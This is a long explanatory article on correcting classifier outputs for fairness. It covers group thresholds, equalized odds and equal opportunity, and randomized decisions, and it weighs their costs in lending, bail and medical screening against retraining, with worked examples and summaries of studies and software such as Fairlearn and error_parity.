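The lender approves people for whom this is less than s, which gives each group a threshold of

1 / (2 + bonus / (the group's repayers as a share of everyone))

The bonuses add up to zero across groups, so with two groups one of them is a penalty. In the example, H's repayers are 44.0% of everyone and L's are 6.0%. A bonus of 0.381 for L and a penalty of the same size for H give thresholds of 11.9% for L (a score of −1) and 88.1% for H (a score of 1). The lender would refuse an applicant from H with an 85% chance of repaying and approve one from L with a 15% chance. The bonuses are again calculated by solving a linear program. Xian and Zhao's version also covers equalized odds, classifiers with more than two outcomes, and rules that have to estimate a person's group.

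Fixed thresholds are enough for equal opportunity only if the ROC curves have no jumps. A real sample has a limited number of scores, and the true positive rate jumps whenever the threshold passes one of them. The four-score lender from the first section is an extreme case. It approves 60.5% of B's repayers with a threshold of 0.2, but no threshold in A gives a true positive rate between 0 and 88.9%. To match 60.5%, it would have to approve a randomly chosen 68% or so of the people in A who score 0.9.

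With more distinct scores, the jumps are smaller and chance plays less of a role. The user guide for Fairlearn, an open-source Python package, includes an example of predicting which hospital patients with diabetes will be readmitted. To equalize true positive rates between men and women exactly, the fitted rule flags women who score above 0.110 and flags those between 0.096 and 0.110 with a probability of 37%. For men the range is 0.099 to 0.104, and the probability is 0.2%. A hospital that could accept a tiny gap in true positive rates could reasonably round each range to a single threshold.

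### Scores and equalized odds

Equalized odds is harder because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate have to match across groups. Fixed thresholds can achieve this only where the groups' ROC curves meet. The curves may meet only at (0, 0), where the lender refuses everyone, and (1, 1), where the lender approves everyone. If they also meet elsewhere, the lender may make many mistakes at that point.

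Randomizing makes many more points available. If the lender switches at random between two thresholds, its error rates lie on the straight line between their points on the ROC curve, at a position set by how often it uses each threshold. The lender can therefore reach any point between the curve and the diagonal, as well as points above the curve where the curve dips below a line joining two of its points. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) calls this area the realizable ROC region. Its method chooses error rates directly within each group's region instead of searching over thresholds.

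The lender draws the region for each group, finds the area that lies in all of them, and picks the point in it with the lowest cost. This point is always on the upper edge of the shared area, which follows whichever group's curve is lowest at each false positive rate. If the point is on a group's own curve, the lender can reach it with a single fixed threshold for that group. If it is below the curve, the lender uses two thresholds, refusing everyone below the lower one, approving everyone above the upper one, and approving people in between with a fixed probability.

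The four-score lender has to do this in both groups. Apart from the two endpoints, no threshold in A gives the same rates as any threshold in B. Straight lines between the available points produce curves that cross where the true positive rate is 69.2% and the false positive rate is 30.8%. To get there, the lender

- approves 77.9% of the people in A who score 0.9, and nobody else in A;
- approves everyone in B who scores 0.3 or more, and 22.1% of those who score 0.1.

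Accuracy falls from 86% to 69.2%, a much larger loss than for C and D, because the base rates of A and B are so far apart. If the lender had only the yes-or-no decisions from its original threshold of 0.5, its best option would be approving 65.5% of repayers and 34.5% of defaulters, for an accuracy of 65.5%. With scores, it can single out the top scorers in A and the middle scorers in B, whom the yes-or-no decisions don't distinguish from other applicants.

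Fixed thresholds can equalize both error rates only where the groups' ROC curves intersect, but randomized thresholds don't have this restriction. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* lists it as a limitation of the method as a whole. In *Attainability and Optimality* (2022), Tang and Zhang proved that a rule without randomness can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions on the data. With randomness, a lender can always satisfy equalized odds and still do better than ignoring the applicants' details, as long as the original classifier was of some use. These results don't settle whether it is acceptable to decide a person's loan or bail partly by chance.

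#### Who is subject to chance

More than one rule can usually reach a given point below a group's curve, and the choice of rule affects who gets a random decision. When Hardt and colleagues applied equalized odds to credit scores, they picked the pair of thresholds with the fewest people between them, so anyone with a very high or very low score gets a decision that doesn't depend on chance.

Fairlearn does it differently. For a group whose curve is too high, it ignores the scores of some people altogether and approves them with a fixed probability equal to the shared false positive rate. This leaves the group's false positive rate alone and lowers its true positive rate. The share of people whose scores it ignores is

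(group's true positive rate − target true positive rate) / (group's true positive rate − false positive rate)

The same method also works for C, where the share is (0.8 − 0.6) / (0.8 − 0.2), or one third. If the lender ignores the classifier for a random third of C and approves 20% of those people at random, the classifier's approvals stand with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 73.3%, and its refusals become approvals with probability 1/3 × 0.2 = 6.7%.

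In the hospital example, the rule equalized both rates across racial groups by ignoring the scores of 44.5% of Asian patients, 31.1% of Hispanic patients, 10.7% of African American patients and 7.1% of white patients. It flagged 51.1% of those patients at random. An Asian patient with the highest possible score therefore had a 78% chance of being flagged, and one with the lowest possible score had a 23% chance. In the group labeled "Other", whose curve was the lowest at that point, the rule always flagged patients with scores above 0.113 and never flagged those with scores below 0.069.

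#### Why the score is enough

Hardt and colleagues proved that the lender loses nothing by using only the score and group if the score is the true probability of repayment given the applicant's group and all the other facts the lender has about them.

A lender can replace a complicated rule that uses every feature with one that uses only the applicant's score and group, without changing the error rates in either group. For each applicant, the lender picks a random person with the same score and group and applies the complicated rule to that person's features. The error rates stay the same because the score already contains everything the features reveal about repayment. Real scores are estimates, so in practice the error rates match only to the extent that the score captures this information.

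### Allowing a small gap

A lender may not need error rates to be exactly equal across groups. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) give a linear program that lets the lender set r, the largest gap it will accept. Popular software lacked an efficient way to do this for equalized odds.

In the strict version, all groups share one point. In the relaxed version, each group has its own point, which has to lie in that group's own region. The program picks the points that minimize

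cost of approving a defaulter × number of defaulters approved + cost of refusing a repayer × number of repayers refused

so that, for any two groups, neither the true positive rates nor the false positive rates differ by more than r. A sample has only a finite number of thresholds, so each region is a polygon and the requirement to stay inside it is a set of linear constraints. Setting r to 0 brings back exact equalized odds, and setting it to 1 removes the constraint.

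The formula above counts people, so it weights the error rates by how many people in each group repay. The paper by Hardt and colleagues gives a corresponding formula for scores, but it adds the two error rates without these weights. As with IBM's code, minimizing that sum gives the fewest errors only when half of all applicants repay.

For H and L, the relaxed program gives the following results:

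| Largest gap allowed | Thresholds in H and L | True positive rates in H and L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 84.1% and 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 5 points | 0.90 and −0.90 | 86.5% and 81.5% | 85.9% |
| 10 points | 0.79 and −0.79 | 88.6% and 78.6% | 87.4% |
| 20 points | 0.59 and −0.59 | 92.1% and 72.1% | 89.7% |
| No limit | 0 and 0 | 97.7% and 50.0% | 92.0% |

Allowing a gap of five points instead of zero recovers 1.8 points of accuracy. Widening the gap from 20 points to the original level of almost 48 recovers only 2.3. Even a lender that cares mostly about accuracy would gain little by returning to the original rule after closing more than half of the gap.

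A small allowance can also reduce the need for randomness. For C and D, allowing a gap of five points lets the lender keep 81.25% of C's approvals and stop randomly approving people the classifier refused. Accuracy is 72.2%, higher than under exact equal opportunity. Cruz and Hardt give an example with scores in which exact equality forces some groups below their own curves. With an allowance of five points, every group moves up to its curve and the rule needs no randomization.

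### Software

Cruz and Hardt released their program as the Python package error_parity. It computes an ROC curve for each group, finds the region under it, solves the linear program, and builds a randomized rule for each group's point. The main alternatives differ in their inputs and in the choices they give the user.

| | Starts from | Allows a chosen gap | Cost of each mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
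| IBM | Yes-or-no predictions | No | Fixed |
| Fairlearn | Scores or yes-or-no predictions | Yes, except for equalized odds | Choice of a few goals |
| error_parity | Scores | Yes | Any |

With error_parity, the user can also choose how to measure the gap under equalized odds. According to *Using the RelaxedThresholdOptimizer*, the default is to limit the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate, but the user can limit their sum instead. Limiting the sum to five points is stricter than limiting each difference to five points.

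The main inputs to Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer are a model, the rates to equalize, and a goal such as accuracy or balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate). To fit the rule, the user supplies the actual outcomes and group membership of a sample of people, along with the features the model needs to compute their scores. For criteria other than equalized odds, the user can also set a maximum allowed gap between groups. Version 0.13.0, released in October 2025 according to piwheels' *fairlearn* page, added this option.

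Several of the default settings could catch out a lender that wants to follow the procedures above:

- The default criterion is demographic parity, so the lender has to ask for equal true positive rates or equalized odds.
- Fitting the rule also retrains the model, unless the lender sets an option called `prefit` to say that the model is already trained. Without it, the classifier that comes out may not be the one the lender meant to leave alone.
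- Before version 0.10, released in December 2023, the tool used a classifier's yes-or-no predictions by default even if scores were available. For the four-score lender, that would have meant an accuracy of 65.5% under equalized odds instead of 69.2%.

To get decisions about new people, the user calls `predict` with each person's features and group membership. Group membership is required, so a lender that leaves it out gets an error instead of a decision. The function also accepts a random seed, which makes the random decisions reproducible.

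## What the correction costs, and who bears it

Imposing equalized odds reduced the lenders' accuracy by between 5 and 17 percentage points in the worked examples. Some loss is unavoidable when a score is already the best possible estimate of each person's chance of repaying.

If an applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, approving them is wrong 30% of the time and refusing them is wrong 70% of the time, so refusing them adds 0.4 expected mistakes. For an applicant whose chance is s, the worse decision adds |2s − 1| expected mistakes. A lender that approves everyone above 50% and refuses everyone else already makes the better decision about each person, so no constraint can reduce its expected mistakes. The same argument works when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, but the break-even chance is no longer 50%.

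The formula also shows why closing part of a gap adds few mistakes. Approving someone with a 45% chance of repaying adds only 0.1 expected mistakes, while approving someone with a 10% chance adds 0.8. A lender that gradually lowers a group's threshold starts with the rejected applicants most likely to repay.

The argument fails if the score is wrong about a group. If people in one group who score 0.45 actually repay 60% of the time, lowering that group's threshold to include them raises accuracy. The argument also applies only to accuracy on the outcome the score predicts. This limit matters a great deal with arrest records.

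### The worst-predicted group sets the limit

Equalized odds can also require a lender to make less accurate decisions about some groups than their scores allow. The lender can reduce accuracy for a group by ignoring some of the scores, but it cannot raise accuracy beyond what the scores allow, so the best error rates that all groups can share lie on whichever group's ROC curve is lowest at each false positive rate.

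Under equalized odds, the worst-predicted group limits accuracy for every group, however small it is. In the example with groups C and D, the classifier had a false positive rate of 20% in both groups but approved 80% of C's repayers and only 60% of D's. Suppose 10 of 1,000 applicants belong to D. Under equal opportunity, the lender could keep its decisions for C and approve a random half of the applicants it now refuses in D. Overall accuracy would fall from 79.9% to 79.8%. Under equalized odds it would fall to 70%, because the lender would have to classify C's 990 applicants as inaccurately as D's 10.

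### What a lender loses

Hardt and colleagues measured these costs on a sample of 301,536 TransUnion FICO credit scores from 2003. The scores run from 300 to 850, and the data cover four groups: Asian, Hispanic, black and non-Hispanic white. The outcome was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months.

Their imaginary lender makes money on people who have more than an 82% chance of avoiding default, as if it earned $18 from each person who repaid and lost $82 on each who didn't. Overall, that chance corresponds to a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans. The most profitable rule finds the 82% point separately in each group, with no fairness requirement. The other rules keep the following shares of its profit:

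| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Using a single threshold for every group loses 0.7% of the maximum profit because a given score doesn't mean exactly the same risk in every group. The loss is small because the people affected are close to break-even; lending to someone with an 80% chance of repaying, for example, costs this lender an average of $2. Under both this rule and the most profitable one, black people who would repay had a much harder time getting a loan than white or Asian people who would.

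Equal opportunity closes that gap but costs the lender 7.2%. The lender has to set its cutoffs further from break-even, approving riskier people in the groups with lower scores and refusing some profitable customers in the groups with higher scores. Lending to someone with a 60% chance of repaying loses an expected $22.

Under equalized odds, the lender loses 19.8%, nearly three times as much, because it can no longer take advantage of the scores' greater accuracy for white people. The lender also becomes more cautious, so people in all four groups who would repay have a slightly harder time getting loans.

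Demographic parity loses 30.2% because the lender must approve the same share of every group even though default rates differ. It also overcorrects by making it easier for black people who would repay to get a loan than for other people who would repay.

These percentages depend on the lender's break-even point, here 82% of borrowers not defaulting, and on the choice to count default on any account. Hardt and colleagues made that choice partly because it shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds more clearly. An 18% chance of default on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance on a new loan. The percentages also leave out what a loan or a refusal is worth to the applicant.

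### What a court loses

In bail decisions, the costs are crime and time in jail. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) estimated them in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, using ProPublica's records for 3,377 black and white defendants in Broward County. The outcome was an arrest for a violent crime within two years.

They trained their own risk model without race as an input, and it predicted slightly better than COMPAS. They compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants, the share COMPAS rated medium or high risk, and prevented as much violent crime as possible within the rule's fairness requirement. They fitted the model and thresholds on 70% of the data, tested them on the rest, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

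| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal detention rates among people who would not commit a violent crime | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The second requirement is equal opportunity, with release as the favorable decision. Since the number of detainees is fixed, each lower-risk person in jail takes the place of a higher-risk person who goes free. Equalizing the rates lowers the detention threshold for white defendants and raises it for black defendants, so the extra detainees are white. The correction also harms the victims of the additional crimes.

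A single threshold avoids these drawbacks but leaves large gaps between groups. It detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not later commit a violent crime, the rates were 32% and 14%.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that without a fairness requirement, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk exceeds a single threshold. They argue that this rule also treats people equally in an important sense, because it holds everyone to the same standard. With separate thresholds, a court might release a black defendant and detain an equally risky white one. They count this in favor of a single threshold, but say it is unclear which policy is best overall.

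Whether that is equal treatment depends on whom we compare. Two people with the same estimated risk get the same decision. But two people who would not reoffend may have very different estimates, and among such defendants in Broward County, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to be in jail. A court using these scores can't treat people equally in both senses.

A single threshold can also be unfair if the score uses better information about one group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues give an example in which 20% of both black and white defendants reoffend and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The score sorts black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but omits what is known about white defendants and assigns them all 20%. The scores are calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, yet the court detains only black defendants. The case for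 a single threshold therefore depends on the score, and an agency has to inspect how the score works.

A court has other ways to reduce the conflict. It could detain fewer people of every race, or replace jail with supervision in the community so that mistakes do less harm. It could also accept a small gap in error rates, which *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* recommends over exact equality, partly because it can raise accuracy.

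### Whether the recorded outcome overstates the cost

The estimates from Broward County use arrests to measure crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that this overstates the cost of fairness, because police arrest offenders of different races at different rates. They cite survey data suggesting that Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users, compared with 29% of drug arrests. A correction may therefore make a model worse at predicting arrests without making it worse at predicting crime.

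An invented example shows how this could happen. Two groups have 1,000 people each, and half of each group has a prior record. In both groups, 60% of people with a record reoffend, as do 20% of those without one. Police catch every reoffender in the first group but only 70% in the second, so the arrest rate among people with a record is 60% in the first group and 42% in the second. A model that labels people high-risk if their chance of arrest is above 50% will label everyone with a record in the first group and nobody in the second.

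| Who gets the high-risk label | Accuracy for arrests | Accuracy for reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| People with a record in the first group | 71% | 65% |
| People with a record in both groups | 67% | 70% |
| Nobody | 66% | 60% |

The last two rules both satisfy demographic parity, and both appear to lose four or five points of accuracy when we measure it by arrests. But one predicts reoffending better than the original model and the other predicts it worse, and we can't tell which is which from the arrest records.

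Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that a constraint could correct too much or too little, but they say it doesn't reduce safety as long as it corrects by no more than the bias in the arrests. The example suggests that safety also depends on how the model reaches equality. The records were accurate for the first group and missed crimes in the second, so the improvement came from labeling more people in the second. Reaching equality by releasing people from the first would have led to more crime.

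Their own experiment doesn't settle the question. They used Fairlearn to train a series of models on the COMPAS data, which is retraining rather than post-processing. The model closest to demographic parity was 30.9% less accurate for Black people than the most accurate model, and 4.5% less accurate for everyone else. They also checked both models against records of who reoffended within two years. Among Black people, wrong high-risk labels fell from 63 to 2, and wrong low-risk labels rose from 107 to 250. Among everyone else, wrong high-risk labels fell from 27 to 1, and wrong low-risk labels rose from 124 to 171. Wrong high-risk labels nearly disappeared in both groups, which looks more like the last row of the table than the second.

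The two sides also disagree about how biased the records are. Corbett-Davies and colleagues accept that arrests are an imperfect measure, but they counted only violent crimes, for which they think the problem is smaller. They cite a study by Skeem and Lowenkamp in which the racial makeup of people arrested for violence matched what victims and offenders reported. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that finds no higher rate of violent offending among Black people after adjusting for factors like neighborhood crime and policing. Adjusted comparisons help explain why rates differ, but a court's forecast depends on how often people reoffend, whatever the reason. The argument that the cost is overstated is therefore much more convincing for drug offenses than for violent ones.

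### Levelling down

When equalized odds brought C's approvals down to D's level, nobody in D benefited. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that this kind of levelling down is common and rarely justified.

Equal opportunity requires groups to have the same true positive rate but doesn't say what that rate should be. Engineers usually pick the most accurate rule that qualifies. Changing the decisions the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these decisions, so the most accurate rule usually raises one group's true positive rate and lowers the other's.

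In one example, a system for predicting lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. A hospital can flag more Black patients for follow-up, though this will lead to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when the hospital decides that flagging even more would produce too many false alarms, it can still equalize the rates of missed cases by flagging fewer white patients. More of their cancers would then go undetected, with no benefit to Black patients.

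Mittelstadt and colleagues ran sample code from Fairlearn and IBM's toolkit, and both lowered the rate for the better-served group. The code changed the training or the data, but they found the same pattern with separate thresholds for each group. Developers can easily miss this because they often report only the gap between groups, which can close because one group gained or because the other lost.

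Some philosophers defend levelling down on principle. Strict egalitarians think equality is good in itself, so if only some people had access to public housing, they would see abolishing it as an improvement in one respect. The usual objection is that a change can't be better if it is better for nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that taking a benefit away can insult the people who asked to share it. For example, Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them.

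Their alternative is to require a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. A lender then gains nothing by making its decisions about the better-served group worse. The earlier groups H and L, whose members were very likely and very unlikely to repay, show what this changes:

| Rule | True positive rate in H | True positive rate in L | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 97.7% | 50.0% | 92.0% |
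| Minimum of 84.1% | 97.7% | 84.1% | 88.1% |
| Most accurate equal opportunity | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Minimum of 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 73.9% |

Applicants in L do equally well under the second and third rules. Moving from one to the other costs four points of accuracy and refuses creditworthy people in H, only to make the two rates match. Mittelstadt and colleagues found something similar on an income dataset. They raised the rate of favorable decisions for women to the level that demographic parity would have given them and left men's decisions alone, and the result was more accurate than demographic parity. (They measured this on the training data.)

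Under the last rule in the table, which achieves full equality without levelling down, the lender approves half of the defaulters in L. This is bad for the lender and possibly for those borrowers too. Choosing a minimum means deciding how many such mistakes are acceptable, and Mittelstadt and colleagues think people should debate that openly rather than simply choose the most accurate rule.

The objection is also weaker when favorable decisions are limited. If a hospital can scan only a fixed number of patients, flagging fewer white patients frees scans for Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down when a scarce resource has gone unfairly to one group, as with funding for men's college sports. Levelling down is hardest to defend when the scans taken from one group go unused.

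### When the decision maker pays

Another, more practical argument for accepting these losses is that they give companies a reason to improve their models. When a lender predicts badly for a group and faces no fairness requirement, the group's creditworthy members bear the consequences, although they can't fix the model. Hardt and colleagues argue that equal opportunity and equalized odds move the cost to the lender, who can respond by collecting better data or finding better features. Mittelstadt and colleagues see a similar use for levelling down as a temporary tactic. Developers could make a model worse for the better-served group, often a company's largest group of customers, until the company improves it for everyone else.

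Hardt and colleagues don't test whether lenders would respond this way. Whether the decision maker bears any of the cost depends on the kind of decision and on how the rule closes the gap in error rates.

| | Cost of more favorable decisions for the worse-served group | Cost of fewer favorable decisions for the better-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | The lender loses money, and defaults can harm borrowers | Repayers go without credit, and the lender loses their business |
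| Bail | Released defendants commit more crimes against victims | People who would not have reoffended wait in jail |
| Cancer screening | The hospital pays for more scans, and more healthy patients undergo them | Patients' cancers go undetected |

Lending fits the argument best. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe a 2023 study of mortgage applications, by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, in which a fairness constraint increased approvals from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for other applicants. Because approvals rose for both groups, the lender would bear most of the cost. The size of that cost is unclear because the model learned from lenders' past decisions rather than from repayment. Its false positive rate rose by 362%, but a false positive here was an approval of someone a lender had turned down, who might well have repaid.

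Even in lending, applicants can bear much of the loss. In the example with 990 applicants in C and 10 in D, equalized odds makes the lender refuse 99 repayers in C whom it used to approve, and the lender loses the profit on those loans. It could approve all 99 again if better data let it predict as well for D as for C, so it has a strong reason to buy that data. Equal opportunity could spare the 99 applicants, but it would lower the lender's accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point, which may be too small a loss to justify buying the data.

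The argument mostly fails for bail decisions, because a worse rule harms defendants and crime victims but doesn't lose the court any money. A hospital is somewhere in between. It pays for the extra scans if it closes the gap by scanning more patients, but its patients bear the harm if it scans fewer.

The decision maker also needs to be able to improve the score. An organization whose vendor controls the model can only ask for a better one or look for another vendor. Hardt and colleagues themselves recommend post-processing only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. An organization that follows this advice has no such investment left to make when it starts applying the correction, at least until new data becomes available.

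Cofone and Khern-am-nuai propose making the companies that supply these models, and in some cases the organizations that use them, legally liable for the harm that inaccurate predictions cause. If a model has a proven discriminatory effect, the supplier would have to show that its data and its choice of outcome to predict were adequate. For bail, this would give the company that supplies the score, and is able to change it, a financial reason to improve it.

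## Testing the correction against retraining and on new data

A lender that controls its own model can retrain it with a fairness requirement built in, instead of using group thresholds. Before choosing, it would want to know which approach makes fewer mistakes for the same gap in error rates, and whether a gap that closes on past applicants stays closed on new ones.

### What retraining could gain in theory

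Hardt and colleagues proved that if a lender's score is the true probability of repayment, no retrained model that uses the same facts about applicants can do better than the best correction based only on score and group. This holds for equalized odds, equal opportunity and any other requirement that depends only on groups, outcomes and decisions.

Real scores only approximate the true probability, so Hardt and colleagues also worked out how much an imperfect score can cost. Take people with the same group and outcome, such as group B's repayers, and compare the share who score above some threshold on the lender's score with the share who would on the best possible score. Let d be the largest such difference for any threshold, group and outcome. If no mistake costs more than 1, then

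expected cost of the corrected rule ≤ expected cost of the best fair rule + 2√2 × d

This is because switching scores changes each error rate by at most d at any given threshold. So if the best score can reach a point on the ROC plot in every group, the lender's score can reach one close to it.

In the earlier example with groups H and L, the bound is much larger than the actual loss of accuracy. Suppose the lender's score is slightly worse, so that repayers in H and L average 1.9 and −0.1 instead of 2 and 0, and nothing else changes. Then d is 4.0 percentage points, and the bound allows accuracy under equalized odds to fall by up to 11.3 points. It falls from 84.1% to 82.9%.

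A lender can't calculate d for its own score because it doesn't know the true probabilities. But the bound is still a reason to work on the score's accuracy first, since a more accurate score leaves less to gain from retraining with a fairness requirement.

### When correcting afterwards goes wrong

The theorem needs a good score, and some classifiers don't supply one. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed a case where post-processing does no better than a coin toss even though an accurate and fair rule exists. Here is a version with 2,000 applicants in two groups, E and F, where the lender knows each person's group and whether their payment record is good or poor:

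| | Good record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| E, repayers | 855 | 95 |
| E, defaulters | 5 | 45 |
| F, repayers | 45 | 5 |
| F, defaulters | 95 | 855 |

Group membership correctly predicts repayment for 95% of people, and the payment record for 90%. Even with poor records, 68% of people in E repay, while only 32% of people in F with good records do. The most accurate classifier therefore approves everyone in E and refuses everyone in F.

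If the lender has only those yes-or-no decisions, it can't tell two people in the same group apart. It can only give everyone in E one chance of a loan and everyone in F another, and equalized odds requires the two chances to be the same, which results in 50% accuracy. A lender that ignored group and approved everyone with a good record would approve 90% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups, for an accuracy of 90%.

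This doesn't contradict the theorem. A model that returned probabilities would give people in E 99.4% if they had good records and 68% if they had poor ones. In F, the figures would be 32% and 0.6%. With thresholds of 80% for E and 20% for F, the lender would approve exactly the people with good records. The classifier lost that accuracy when it reduced four probabilities to two answers, so there is good reason to ask a vendor for scores.

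Scores don't always help, though. In a second example from Woodworth and colleagues, the model can use only one feature. It uses group membership, which predicts slightly better than payment records, and gives everyone in E a score of 95% and everyone in F a score of 5%. No threshold on these scores can recover the information in the payment records. A lender that required fairness during training would have used the records instead.

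Woodworth and colleagues conclude that a lender has to consider fairness during training to be sure of an accurate rule. But they also prove that finding the best fair classifier is impractical in the worst case, even for simple linear models, assuming a certain logic problem is hard. Training methods therefore rely on approximations, which have their own drawbacks. Which approach works better in practice depends on how often real data resemble the example.

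### What happened on real data

Cruz and Hardt investigated this by training 11,000 models. They used four ordinary model types: gradient boosting and random forests (which both combine many decision trees), neural networks and logistic regression. They paired these with five fairness methods, two that change the data and three that change the training. Some pairings don't work, so there were 20 combinations, including the four ordinary types on their own. They trained 50 versions of each combination with randomly chosen settings, for a total of 1,000 models per evaluation.

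The 11 evaluations used six datasets. Five evaluations used US census survey data on four racial groups to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance coverage. Five more repeated these with only Black and white people. The last used a survey of medical care to predict who would use a lot of care.

According to Cruz and Hardt, earlier comparisons were often misleading for two reasons. Researchers compared exact equality under post-processing with approximate equality, which is easier to achieve, under other methods. They also started from different models, so a method could look better at closing gaps only because its starting model had a better score.

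The relaxed linear program described earlier deals with the first problem, because it can match whatever gap another method leaves. For the second, they introduced "unprocessing", which takes a model trained to be fair, drops the fairness requirement, and chooses the group thresholds that give the most accurate decisions. Suppose one model is 84% accurate with a gap of 20 points, and a fairness-trained model is 80% accurate with a gap of 5. Neither is clearly better. If unprocessing raises the second model's accuracy to 82%, the first has the better score, and we would expect it to be more accurate than the fairness-trained model once its own thresholds bring its gap down to 5 points.

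In each evaluation, they unprocessed all 1,000 models and picked the most accurate one, regardless of fairness. They then set its thresholds for a series of allowed gaps, one percentage point apart, and compared the results with the original models on separate test data. In every evaluation, the corrected model matched or beat all the others at every gap size, within the 95% confidence intervals.

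Post-processing was also much faster. Solving the linear program usually took a few seconds once the scores were available, while two of the training methods took 10 to 100 times as long as ordinary gradient boosting.

Fairness methods can still be useful despite this result. In three of the five census tasks with four groups, one of them produced the model with the highest accuracy before post-processing. A lender with time to spare could reasonably try a few, in case one produces a better score, then choose the most accurate model and close the gap in error rates with thresholds.

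### How far the result extends

All of these datasets were tables of facts about people, where gradient boosting tends to give scores close to the true probabilities. Cruz and Hardt think this is why cases like E and F never came up. They didn't test images or text. They also left out two popular datasets. COMPAS had problems with how its data were collected, and German Credit has only 1,000 records from the 1970s. The medical survey was by far the smallest dataset they used, with about 49,000 records, and its results were the least certain.

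Some of the evaluations were also easy, with so little gap to close that it was hard to tell methods apart. When the data included only Black and white people, the most accurate model had a gap of under 10 points in four of the five census tasks, and under 1 point in two. The four-group versions are more informative. For income, the initial gap was 38 points with four groups and 16 with two.

The corrected models also used each person's race at test time, so an agency that can't do this can't apply the best-performing rule.

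Smaller studies disagree with one another. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) adds a fairness penalty during training and reports 83.3% accuracy on an income dataset, against 80.3% for equalized-odds post-processing. Both methods left gaps of about two points between groups. But the scores from the penalized model also ranked people better, with a randomly chosen positive case outscoring a randomly chosen negative one 90% of the time, against 84% with post-processing. Some of the accuracy advantage may therefore come from a better score, and unprocessing would show whether it does.

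*You Only Debias Once* (2025) also favors training, partly because group thresholds didn't produce a smooth trade-off between accuracy and fairness in its experiments. The relaxed program does produce one, so that problem is limited to particular software. The paper's other objection, that thresholds require sensitive attributes at test time, applies to the method itself.

*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) trains a small additional model to adjust an existing model's predictions. On three standard datasets, including COMPAS, this achieved almost the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness as training the whole model against a second model that predicts people's groups.

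Post-processing may have a particular advantage when the training data are distorted. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared ways to reduce disparities in models trained on synthetic records, which are generated with added noise to protect real people's privacy. Correcting the outputs consistently reduced disparities the most. Equalized-odds post-processing was among the most reliable methods, while the version designed to preserve calibration gave the most variable results.

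#### Doing both

A lender might hope to gain more by retraining first and then correcting the remaining gap in error rates. Woodworth and colleagues give a theoretical reason to try this. They proved that if a classifier's largest gap in error rates is α, closing it completely lowers accuracy by at most α. If retraining reduced the gap to 3 points, the correction would therefore lower accuracy by at most 3 points.

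Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, combined retraining with post-processing on Brazilian exam records and US income data. They trained each model until its equalized-odds gap fell below a preset level, between 10 and 20 points, and then adjusted its outputs. This helped slightly in some cases, but the combination usually performed somewhere between the two methods used alone, so a lender shouldn't assume that using both is better than using one. Their tasks had four or more possible outcomes and their rules didn't use group membership at test time, so ordinary group thresholds might behave differently.

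### How much data the thresholds need

Whichever approach a lender chooses, it sees only a sample of applicants. If it measures a true positive rate on n repayers, the standard error of that rate is

√(rate × (1 − rate) / n)

Suppose the lender from the first section now approves 95% of repayers in both A and B, and checks this on new applicants who include 800 repayers in A and 200 in B. The standard errors of the measured approval rates are 0.8 points for A and 1.5 points for B. Even if the true rates are equal, the measured rates could easily differ by up to 3.4 points, so a measured gap of 2 points would be no reason to change the thresholds.

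The smallest combination of group and outcome usually determines how precise the test is. Woodworth and colleagues give a number of people that is always enough to distinguish a classifier with no gap from one with a gap of at least α, with a probability of error no greater than δ:

16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × share of people in the rarest combination)

For a gap of 10 points, a 5% probability of error, and a rarest combination that makes up 5% of the population, this comes to about 207,000 people. That number is a worst-case guarantee, and ordinary sampling formulas give a figure closer to 10,000. By either method, the lender needs four times as many people to detect a gap half as large, and twice as many if the rarest combination is half as common.

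A confidence interval shows how uncertain a measured gap is. Cruz and Hardt calculated theirs by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the test data, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and measuring the gap in each one. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results. Bootstrapping also works when there are several groups, where no simple formula gives an interval for the largest gap between any two of them.

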